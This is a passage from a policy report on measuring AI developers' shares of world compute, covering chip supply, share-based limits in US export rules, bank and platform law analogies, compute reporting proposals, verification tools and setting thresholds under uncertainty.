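Chip production is growing, but not fast enough to meet demand. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $21.7 billion in a single quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is more than it earned from AI chips and networking in all of its 2024 financial year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes an increasingly strained semiconductor supply chain, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage slows the growth of world compute, but it can make shares change faster,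 because developers with the most money or the earliest contracts get chips that others wanted.

Capital spending is the hardest constraint on a five-year projection. Hyperscalers have been increasing their spending by about 70 per cent a year. With the 49 per cent annual improvement in performance per dollar, that implies about 2.5 times as much new compute each year, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. For sales to triple every year, spending would have to double every year. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of gross world product. Four more doublings would bring it to $16 trillion in 2030, roughly 15 per cent of today's world output.

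Money may run short well before that. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which further growth would depend on borrowing, outside investors or savings. If spending levelled off, the stock would keep growing for years, but by a smaller factor each year. If the stock grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, a company that bought no chips would lose half its share in about 20 months, instead of less than eight.

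## Share-based limits in export licensing, banking and platform law

No known law divides a company's compute by the world total, but regulators use other proportions. Two American export rules restricted where AI chips could go by setting limits as fractions of a company's chip stock or sales. International bank supervisors score banks by their share of the largest banks' combined activity, and the European Union applies its strictest platform rules to services whose users equal about a tenth of its population or more. All four use totals that are easier to obtain than the world's stock of AI chips.

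### Fractions of a company's own chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. One let approved data-centre companies from the United States and 18 listed allies and partners build in most of the world without a licence for each shipment, provided they kept most of their computing power in those 19 countries.

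BIS put the limits in a supplement to its regulations. The last column below applies them to an American company that owns 300,000 H100e.

| Limit on the company's AI computing power | Who had to meet it | Maximum for the example company |
|---|---|---|
| 25% outside the 19 listed countries | All companies approved under this exception | 75,000 H100e |
| 7% in any one country outside that group | All companies approved under this exception | 21,000 H100e |
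| 50% outside the United States | American companies only | 150,000 H100e |

BIS defined the denominator as the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so nobody had to estimate the world's total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Rented chips counted toward their owner's total. If a different company operated the chips, BIS required both the owner and the operator to have approval.

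A company could raise its limits by buying more chips at home. To install 42,000 H100e in one country outside the group, the company in the example would have to own 600,000 in total. If it had 21,000 H100e in that country and scrapped 60,000 in the United States, the share of its compute in that country would rise from 7 to 8.75 per cent. The supplement prohibits transferring or installing more than the limit, so it is unclear whether a company would break the rule by reducing its compute elsewhere.

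Each February and August, the company also had to report to BIS the chips it had at each facility, including chips delivered but not yet installed and those lost, broken, moved or resold. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit both the records and the facilities. If the company failed to comply, BIS could withdraw its approval. These checks were necessary because an approved company would gain by overstating its total, which would make its foreign share look smaller.

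The supplement also barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models outside the listed countries without permission, but let them fine-tune one there if this took no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in the original training. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore be fine-tuned with up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cloud company would have needed the developer's figure for the original training to know when its customer had reached the limit.

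### Fixed allocations that behaved like a share

Companies that did not qualify for the worldwide approval could seek a national one, which allowed a fixed amount of computing power in each country. BIS based these amounts on the clusters it expected developers to need for the largest models, and wanted the allocations to stay about 12 months behind those needs.

The table converts the allocations into H100s and compares them with the world stock at the end of each period. Stock figures up to the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's estimates, and later figures are based on the growth rates in the previous section.

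| Period | Allocation per company and country (TPP) | H100s | Estimated world stock (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 8.8 million | 0.45% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 20 million | 0.5% |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 | 53 million | 0.5% |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 138 million | 0.23% |

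For two years, a schedule of absolute numbers would have stayed close to half a per cent of the world stock. Companies could have known their limits years in advance, and BIS would not have had to measure the world total. But the match depended on a good forecast and would have ended in 2027, when the allocation stopped rising each quarter. BIS planned to review later allocations every year.

Buyers without either approval shared a separate allocation for their country of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or 0.25 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025 and less than 0.1 per cent a year later. BIS could double the allocation for countries that gave security assurances.

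According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS would track these country totals by adding up the computing power in the licences it granted, and would publish the running total. This did not require inspecting data centres. But chips that went to approved companies did not count towards a country's allocation, so the published total, though an accurate record of licences, could have greatly understated the country's compute. A country that had reached its limit could have held far more than 50,000 H100s.

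One exception in the rule, for small purchases, allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. An exporter could not know how much others had sold to the same buyer, so the buyer had to certify that the order would not take its total over the limit, and tell BIS when it reached the limit.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, and that BIS announced that month that its officials would not enforce it. There is therefore no record of how companies would have calculated their fractions or how often BIS would have disagreed.

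### H200 sales to China

A year later BIS set a limit based on a ratio of sales. The Nvidia H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, and until January 2026 BIS's default was to refuse licences to export it to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. To qualify, an exporter must show, among other things, that sales to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of sales to customers in the United States.

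The limit allows one chip for China for every two sold to American customers, so China can receive at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could seek licences to sell China up to 500,000. Those chips would raise the compute that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025 from about 1.2 million to 1.7 million H100e. Smuggled chips would add to both figures.

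The rule's introduction calculates the fraction from the amount of "product" shipped, while the regulation itself uses total processing performance. For a single chip model, the results could differ only if the manufacturer had changed the specification, which is one reason applicants must explain any changes since launch.

The regulation counts American sales from the first commercial shipment until the date of the application. This total never falls, so an exporter's limit does not shrink when American customers move on to newer chips. The limit applies separately to each product, so strong American sales of one eligible chip would not allow a manufacturer to send more of another to China.

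The applicant provides the American sales figure, and BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the accuracy of relevant parts of the certification by any method it chooses. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment. It can confirm each chip's processing performance, but it does not count how many chips the manufacturer has sold.

BIS can check sales to China more easily than sales to American customers. The new policy covers only chips exported from the United States, so each shipment passes through American export procedures. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also links the policy to a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they first enter the United States. Domestic sales leave no export record, so BIS would have to compare the applicant's figure for those sales with company accounts or import data. A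 distributor that applied for a licence might not know the figure without help from the manufacturer.

### The return to a fixed number

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another ten months. Officials drafted a new worldwide licensing rule in March 2026, but it did not replace the Diffusion Rule. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 replaced worldwide licensing with controls on particular destinations and uses, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule also abolished the approval scheme for data-centre companies, along with its 25, 7 and 50 per cent limits.

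BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100s, roughly 0.001 per cent of the estimated world stock.

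This threshold is a fixed number, but it resolves two of the issues that a share threshold raises. It counts chips by who uses them, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting. It also combines data centres that share work or copy data between them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so an operator gains nothing by splitting one service among connected sites.

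To apply the threshold, exporters need to know who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks. Someone therefore has to establish what the chips are running when a company uses them for recommendations, which is the more intrusive option, and BIS has accepted it.

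### How supervisors score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors, has used shares for more than a decade. It identifies banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system, and those banks must hold extra capital. Its method scores each bank on size, connections to other banks, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity and activity across borders. Each category carries a fifth of the total weight, and most contain several indicators. For each indicator:

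score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000

Suppose a bank has €2 trillion of exposures, the Committee's measure of size, and the banks in the sample have €100 trillion in total. Its 2 per cent share gives it 200 points for size, which adds 40 points to its overall score. If it also had 2 per cent of every other indicator, its overall score would be 200. Banks qualify for the list at 130 points, a weighted average share of 1.3 per cent. Around 30 banks are on the list, and national supervisors can use their judgement to add banks that score lower.

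The sample contains the 75 largest banks by exposures, along with any that were on the previous year's list and others that supervisors add. The Committee does not try to measure all banking in the world. Banks report their figures to national supervisors, who check them. The Committee then converts the amounts into euros and publishes the sample totals each year, so anyone with a bank's published indicators can reproduce its score.

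A bank still cannot know its score in advance, because the score depends on what other banks report. The US Federal Reserve deals with this by adding a second calculation that replaces the annual totals with fixed coefficients based on data from the early 2010s. An American bank can work out this second score from its own accounts, and it must hold the higher of the two resulting amounts of extra capital. As with fixed compute thresholds, the drawback is that scores rise as the economy grows, even if the banks' relative positions have not changed.

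Some banks also lower their figures by reducing their activities at the end of the year, when the Committee measures them, and expanding again in January. In March 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

### Platform users in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. These duties include assessing the risks their services pose to society and paying for independent audits. Legislators chose the number because it was about 10 per cent of the EU's population.

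The threshold is a fixed number of users, which the Commission must reset if the population rises or falls by at least 5 per cent. The new threshold is 10 per cent of the new population, rounded to the nearest million. Between revisions, a platform can compare its user count with the number in the statute. The population figure comes from official statistics, which nobody has much reason to dispute.

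Platforms dispute their user counts. They must publish an average every six months, but the Commission can also rely on other information. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells other companies' goods alongside its own. It had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million should count, an estimate based on the other companies' share of its sales. The EU's General Court rejected its challenge in September 2025. Zalando could not separate the customers who had seen other sellers' listings from those who had not, so the Commission was allowed to count them all.

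A week later the same court ruled for Meta and TikTok in a case about the supervision fees that large platforms pay. User numbers affect the fees, and the court held that the Commission should have set its method for counting users in a delegated act, not in decisions addressed to individual companies. It left the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the mistake. A compute regulator could similarly lose in court if it changed its method for converting chips into H100e without following the proper legal procedure, even if the new method was better.

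The Zalando judgment is more encouraging for a compute regulator. Under a similar rule for compute, all of Google's or Meta's chips would count unless the company could show which ones it used for advertising rather than AI research.

### The four rules side by side

| Rule | What it compares | Source of the denominator | Frequency of updating | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, limits for approved companies | Company's compute in a place ÷ its own total | The company, with BIS audits | Reports every six months | No test, because BIS never enforced it |
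| H200 rule | Performance sent to China and Macau ÷ performance shipped to US customers | The applicant, with checks by BIS | Each licence application | Introduction and regulation describe the ratio differently |
| Basel bank score | Bank's activity ÷ total for a sample of large banks | The Committee, from reports that supervisors check | Every year | Some banks shrink at year end |
| Digital Services Act | Platform's users against 45 million, about 10% of the population | Official population statistics | When the population changes by 5% | Court cases over user counts and the counting method |

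Under both export rules, one company can supply both the numerator and the denominator, so a regulator can verify the share by auditing that company. Under the Digital Services Act, the denominator is public and changes slowly. The Basel score most resembles a share of world compute because it compares each institution with its rivals and changes when they grow.

### Where the comparison with compute fails

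The Basel Committee can publish a reliable total because national supervisors could already demand figures from every large bank, and banks already kept audited accounts in money. No similar network of supervisors covers AI chips, and no regulator could require reports from every large chip owner.

A compute regulator could copy the Basel Committee and measure each company's compute against the total for a sample of large owners. It would not have to find every chip, but a share of the sample total would correspond to a fixed share of world compute only if the sample's coverage stayed the same. If the sample were the five hyperscalers, which own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, a company with 1 per cent of the world total would have compute equal to 1.4 per cent of theirs. If the five owned only 60 per cent, that figure would be 1.7 per cent, even though the company's share of the world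 total had not changed. The regulator would also need a way to choose the sample. The Basel Committee ranks banks by a figure they already report, but a compute regulator would have to know who held the most chips before it could decide whom to ask.

Compute also grows too quickly for the timetables in these laws. The EU revises its platform threshold after a 5 per cent change in population, which can take decades. At its 2025 growth rate, the world's stock of AI chips grows by 5 per cent every 16 days. Under the Basel process, a bank's figures for the end of 2025 determine the extra capital it must hold from January 2028, two years later. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold each year, it would be nearly seven times as large by then. Under a compute rule with the same delay, a company that held 3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 and bought no more chips would hold about 0.4 per cent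 when its duties began.

Units of compute are also less settled. The Basel Committee can convert dollars into euros at a published exchange rate, but there is no single rate for converting a chip such as the H20 into H100e, because how many H100s it is worth depends on the workload. Even counting people under the Digital Services Act has led to litigation over whom to include.

Finally, a bank's relative size is part of the danger that supervisors want to measure. If a bank handles a large share of the world's payments, its customers may have nowhere else to go when it fails. The same reason could justify measuring shares for a regulator worried about dependence on one AI developer, but not for one worried about what a model can do.

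## What regulators could require companies to report

Bank supervisors can calculate shares because every large bank must send them figures. A regulator measuring shares of world compute would need similar reports from the companies that make, rent out, house or use AI chips. The United States came closest to requiring such reports between October 2023 and January 2025.

### Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule

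President Biden's order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require two kinds of report. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety, had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The second report is closer to the data needed for a share threshold, because it covered anyone with a large cluster, whether or not they trained models.

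BIS began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal changed the definition of a large cluster, so later accounts give different network speeds depending on which definition they use.

| Trigger | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
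| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster: network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster: location | Machines in a single data centre | No such condition |
| Cluster: maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |

Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero, which can double the advertised speed. The proposal ruled out using that higher figure but did not specify a number format. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 50,000 in 8-bit. Those clusters would represent 0.5 and 0.25 per cent of the world stock at the end of 2025.

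A company with 200,000 H100s, or 1 per cent of the world stock, could keep them in five unconnected clusters of 40,000 without having to report any of the clusters. Under a law based on shares, regulators would have to add up all the compute a company holds.

Under the proposal, a company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it had carried out a training run or cluster purchase above the triggers, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) gives the possible penalties as a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

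These reports would not have given BIS enough information to calculate shares. A company had to report when it acquired or developed a cluster, and trade groups complained that they could not tell whether companies had to report the same cluster again. A list of new clusters shows only what companies have added, but calculating a share requires knowing everything they hold on one date. The proposal also listed four topics for BIS's questions, which did not include a cluster's location or computing power, although the order had required companies to report both. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could still have asked about them.

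### Objections, and what happened to the rule

BIS estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each. Three trade-group comments, CCIA (2024), SIIA (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), called this too low. The Chamber said companies would need input from their infrastructure, testing, forecasting and legal teams. None of the three offered its own estimate. Even if the true burden were ten times as high, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work, a small expense for an owner of 200,000 H100s, who has spent about $5 billion on chips. Counting chips should also take less work than answering questions about a model's safety.

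All three groups wanted annual reports, or at most two a year in the case of CCIA and SIIA. But at the 2025 rate, the world stock of compute triples between annual reports, compared with growth of about 32 per cent between quarterly ones. As a compromise, companies could report once a year and give their holdings at the end of each quarter. The regulator would receive the figures late, but it could compare every company with the world total for the same date.

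Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for limited government, objected to the proposal's legal basis. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, and the group argued that AI was not an emergency that justified using it. BIS had already said in the proposal that the Act expressly lets the government collect information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. A legislature could avoid this dispute by creating the reporting duty in a new statute.

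Some objections would not apply to a hardware count. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) asked BIS to adjust the reports for open-source models to avoid disadvantaging their developers. A chip count would not depend on how the owner released its models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack. Executive Order 14179, which some accounts credit with the revocation, came three days later and told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). In February 2026, FR Tracker, an unofficial record of federal rules, still listed no final version of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

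Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that major developers and compute providers responded to the government's compulsory survey. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concludes that the order proved that compute reporting is administratively workable. That conclusion is fair for a single survey, but nobody has tested whether companies would file complete and accurate figures every quarter.

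### Chipmakers: sales by customer

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported the proposed rule but wanted it to cover more companies. Its response, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked BIS to collect reports from chipmakers on large purchases, from data centres on the chips they contain, and from developers on the hardware they use. BIS could then check one company's report against another's.

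Reports from chipmakers would improve estimates of total world compute the most. A regulator would no longer have to estimate sales from revenue and assumed prices, and it could identify the first buyer of the roughly 22 per cent of chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a named owner. Only a few companies would have to report, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are already subject to American law. The chips that China has bought legally or made itself make up about 6 per cent of the world total. Even if the reports left out all of these chips, a company with exactly 1 per cent of world compute would appear to have 1.06 per cent.

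Reporting should add little work for manufacturers, because they already keep invoices. They could report the chip model, quantity, buyer and delivery date and leave out the price, which is probably the detail they most want to protect. Google and Amazon, which make chips for their own use, would have to report their internal deliveries.

The first buyer of a chip is often a firm that assembles servers, so those firms would have to report where they sent the servers. Later sales are harder to follow. Chaudhry wanted companies to report large resales too, but smugglers would not report theirs. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule* describes BIS guidance for sellers on warning signs such as sudden jumps in orders, residential addresses and buyers without a suitable data centre. Sales reports also cannot show when a buyer switches a chip on, retires it or rents it to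 someone else.

American export law offers a partial precedent. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that an interim rule of January 2025 introduced chip-related reporting for certain higher-risk customers, and that BIS planned to make the rule final. A worldwide licensing system would also have given BIS a record of every foreign sale, but the Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

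### Cloud companies: large customers

Cloud companies can identify customers who rent compute and don't appear in sales records. This matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented nearly all their compute at the end of 2025.

In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed "know your customer" checks for compute, modelled on banks' identity checks. In Ansari's summary, a provider would verify who a large customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the chips for. The provider would also add up the customer's chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours of use) and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A 10^26 FLOP run on 32,000 H100s for 90 days takes about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at half of a 10^26 threshold would come at about 35 million.

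In 2024, Heim and other researchers proposed a wider role for cloud companies. The companies would secure their systems, keep records for regulators, verify what customers do and cut off those that break the rules. The researchers rated record-keeping highly feasible because providers already log chip types, hours, power and network use for billing and fraud detection. They judged that providers could not yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

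Executive Order 14110 adopted part of this idea by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models. Foreign firms reselling American cloud services would have to check their customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. The department proposed these rules in January 2024. Ansari wrongly describes the order itself as imposing them. The rules would not have helped to measure OpenAI's or Anthropic's share, because both companies are American. Chaudhry asked for checks on domestic customers as well.

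The 2026 export rule on remote access to chips has since introduced a legal requirement to identify certain foreign customers, but it does not give the regulator a list of everyone who rents a large number of chips.

To build such a list, the regulator would need a much lower cut-off for each cloud provider's report than for a developer's total share. Suppose providers report only customers that rent at least 10,000 H100e. A developer that rents slightly fewer from each of 20 providers could hold almost 200,000 H100e, or 1 per cent of the 2025 total, without appearing in any report. With a cut-off of 1,000 H100e, it could rent no more than 20,000 from the same 20 providers without being reported. Providers would also have to use the same identification number for each customer and its subsidiaries, so that the regulator could add the rentals together.

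Reports from cloud providers leave out companies that run their own chips. Filing costs providers money, and customers may also distrust a provider that discusses them with the government.

### Data-centre operators: chips and power by site

Site reports would show how many chips are running, so a regulator would no longer have to assume a delay between sale and use. They would also show where the chips are, so the regulator could count them toward the right country's share.

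The European Union already requires reports from data centres, though for energy policy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report data such as energy and water use to a European database every year. A site could reach that level with about 500 H100 chips, at roughly a kilowatt each. The requirement therefore covers sites far too small to notice from space, but many operators did not file in the first round. If large cloud companies file for every site and smaller firms for only half of theirs, the reports will exaggerate the large companies' shares of compute, just as uneven voluntary disclosure does.

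Power is also a poor substitute for a chip count, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. The regulator would have to add two columns to the European form, for the model and number of AI chips. Operators that own their machines know both. An operator that only rents out space and electricity would have to ask its tenants or pass the reporting duty on to them.

### Developers: compute used

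Only a developer can add up all the chips it uses, including those it rents in several countries and those its parent company owns. It could report the most H100 equivalents (H100e) it controlled in each quarter, with a separate figure for each provider. For Google and Meta, this report would replace outsiders' guesses about how each company divides its chips between AI research and other uses.

The regulator would have to define precisely how to count operations, because small choices can determine whether a run reaches the trigger. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the proposed rule counted as two operations. A developer that treated it as one would count a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP as 0.8 × 10^26, below the trigger. CCIA and SIIA both asked BIS to follow counting principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

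Developers have an obvious reason to report too little if a higher figure would bring duties. That is why a second report on the same chips is useful. Take Northmere, the cloud company in the earlier example, which owns 300,000 H100e and rents 220,000 of them to an AI developer:

| Who reports | What they report (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 300,000 delivered to Northmere |
| Northmere, as site operator | 280,000 running and 20,000 in storage |
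| Northmere, as cloud company | 220,000 rented to the developer |
| The developer | 190,000 rented from Northmere |

The first two rows agree, so Northmere has probably declared all its chips. The last two differ by 30,000 H100e. The developer's own figure gives it 0.95 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and Northmere's figure gives it 1.1 per cent. The regulator can resolve the difference by asking both companies for the lease. If the companies had agreed to give the same false number, their reports would match and the regulator would need evidence from another source.

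### Checking reports from outside

Epoch AI's work on satellite images and building permits shows how a regulator could find undeclared sites, but it is less useful for checking an exact chip count. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s at one campus, which would need about 100 megawatts, and analysts estimate 250 megawatts from the cooling equipment. Most of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the campus's capacity is probably at least 179 megawatts. Either the company has left out many chips or much of the building is empty. An estimate of 130 megawatts would fit both an honest report and one that omitted 30,000 chips.

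Electricity meters give a better figure than cooling units, and operators and utilities already have them, but meter readings cannot show what the machines are doing. Ansari found no published study of how often someone monitoring power use would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

Software that examines power, network and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though in tests where nobody tried to disguise the work. It would not show whether a company uses its chips for advertising or frontier research, because the recommendation systems used in advertising also need training.

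Ansari sorts 20 such tools by how soon governments could use them. These are the ones most relevant to counting chips:

| Tool | Readiness | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Available now | An exact count at the sites inspectors visit |
| Chip registry | Near term | The owner of each chip, from factory to disposal |
| Location checks by software | Near term | The approximate place where a chip is running |
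| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | The number of operations each chip performs |

Inspections are technically feasible, but they take a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could count the servers at a random sample of declared sites, which would make a false report risky even if they never visited most sites.

A registry would give every advanced chip a unique number and record each change of owner. This is feasible partly because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. Chaudhry proposed starting with chips in large American clusters. But to measure shares of world compute, the registry would also have to include small clusters and foreign buyers, and owners would have to report every resale and retired chip.

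Location checks could show when a registered chip has moved. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless another device can answer in its place. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari cites, estimated that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The checks would help correct estimates of each country's share of compute for smuggling, but they would not show who is renting a chip.

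Built-in meters would provide the most detail but are the furthest from use. H100s already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner might alter them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version could take between 18 months and four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. Meters could spread faster if the world's stock of chips grew quickly. If the stock tripled every year and every new chip had a meter, 89 per cent of the stock would have one after two years, compared with 56 per cent if the stock grew by a factor of 1.5 each year.

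### Trade secrets, security and foreign holders

All these reports would give a regulator valuable commercial information. A chipmaker's rivals could use its customer list to decide whom to approach, and a developer's planned purchases could reveal its strategy. The proposed rule treated the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

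A share threshold can work with confidential reports if the regulator publishes only the world total. Each company could then divide its own holding by that total to calculate its share. A competitor could subtract its own holding from the total, but it would learn only the combined holding of all the others.

Security is a harder problem, because a complete list of large AI sites and their owners would attract spies and saboteurs. SIIA cited recent breaches of government data and criticised BIS's plan to collect reports by email, because someone who broke into one inbox might find both an encrypted file and its password. It recommended a secure portal, an isolated database and strict limits on what BIS collected. Calculating shares of world compute requires only chip counts, owners, users and dates, so the regulator could avoid collecting model designs and test results. It could also store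 site addresses separately and let only inspectors see them.

Foreign holders of compute are the largest remaining gap in measuring companies' shares of the world total. The proposed rule covered companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, but did not mention their foreign subsidiaries. An American group might have avoided reporting a cluster by buying it through a subsidiary abroad. A law could prevent this by requiring the parent to report for the whole group. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly counted the chips of parents and subsidiaries together.

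It is harder for the United States to require reports from a foreign company with no American parent. It could make regular reports a condition of selling the company chips, but that would not work for a buyer of Chinese or smuggled chips. Other governments may also resist reporting to Washington. Ansari describes strong objections based on sovereignty, especially to chips that a foreign power could switch off remotely. Some researchers reply that several governments could share control of the switch, though nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. A reporting duty doesn't require a switch. Each government could collect reports from its own companies and exchange national totals with the others, which would give every regulator the same denominator without sending any company's records abroad.

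## Setting a cut-off when the data are uncertain

Even with compulsory reports, a regulator will find companies whose share of world compute could be above or below the legal threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value. Applying one therefore turns an estimate into a yes-or-no answer.

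### A 10 per cent threshold at the end of 2025

Suppose a law had placed duties on any developer using more than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.743 million H100 chips and Google DeepMind 1.583 million. The world total was about 20 million if the law counted all chips sold. If it counted only chips in operation, the total was about 16 million if chips took one quarter to enter service, or about 12 million if they took two.

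| World total (H100e) | 10% line (H100e) | OpenAI's share (90% interval) | Google DeepMind's share (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2.0 million | 8.7% (6.3–10.9%) | 7.9% (5.0–12.7%) |
| 16 million | 1.6 million | 10.9% (7.8–13.7%) | 9.9% (6.3–15.9%) |
| 12 million | 1.2 million | 14.5% (10.4–18.2%) | 13.2% (8.4–21.2%) |

The intervals in the table allow for errors in the developer's compute but not in the world totals. Only one of the six intervals, OpenAI's with a world total of 12 million, is entirely above the cut-off. With the same estimate of OpenAI's chips, an official who chose a world total of 20 million would exempt the company, and one who chose 16 million would regulate it.

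Dividing OpenAI's lowest figure by the largest world total gives a share of 6.3 per cent, and dividing its highest by the smallest gives 18.2 per cent. The range between these two shares is not a 90 per cent interval. There is a 5 per cent chance that OpenAI's compute is below the bottom of its range. If there were also a 5 per cent chance that the world total was above the top of its range, and the two errors were independent, both would occur together in only one case in 400.

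The errors are not independent either, because the delay between a chip's sale and its use affects both figures. A longer delay reduces the world's operating total. It also means that OpenAI had fewer of Nvidia's newer chips, which deliver more compute for the same electricity. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about the delay changes the estimated compute per megawatt by a factor of between 0.83 and 1.16. Matching each delay with its own world total gives:

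- half a quarter: (1.743 million × 1.16) ÷ 18 million ≈ 11.2%
- one quarter: 1.743 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 10.9%
- two quarters: (1.743 million × 0.83) ÷ 12 million ≈ 12.1%

The figure of 18 million is halfway between the totals for no delay and a one-quarter delay. OpenAI's share changes much less here than in the table, because the two effects partly cancel out.

A joint simulation handles this by using the same delay on both sides of the division:

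1. Draw a delay at random from its plausible range.
2. Calculate the world's operating compute for that delay.
3. Draw values for the other uncertain inputs, such as OpenAI's power capacity, and calculate its compute with the same delay.
4. Divide, record the share, and repeat thousands of times.

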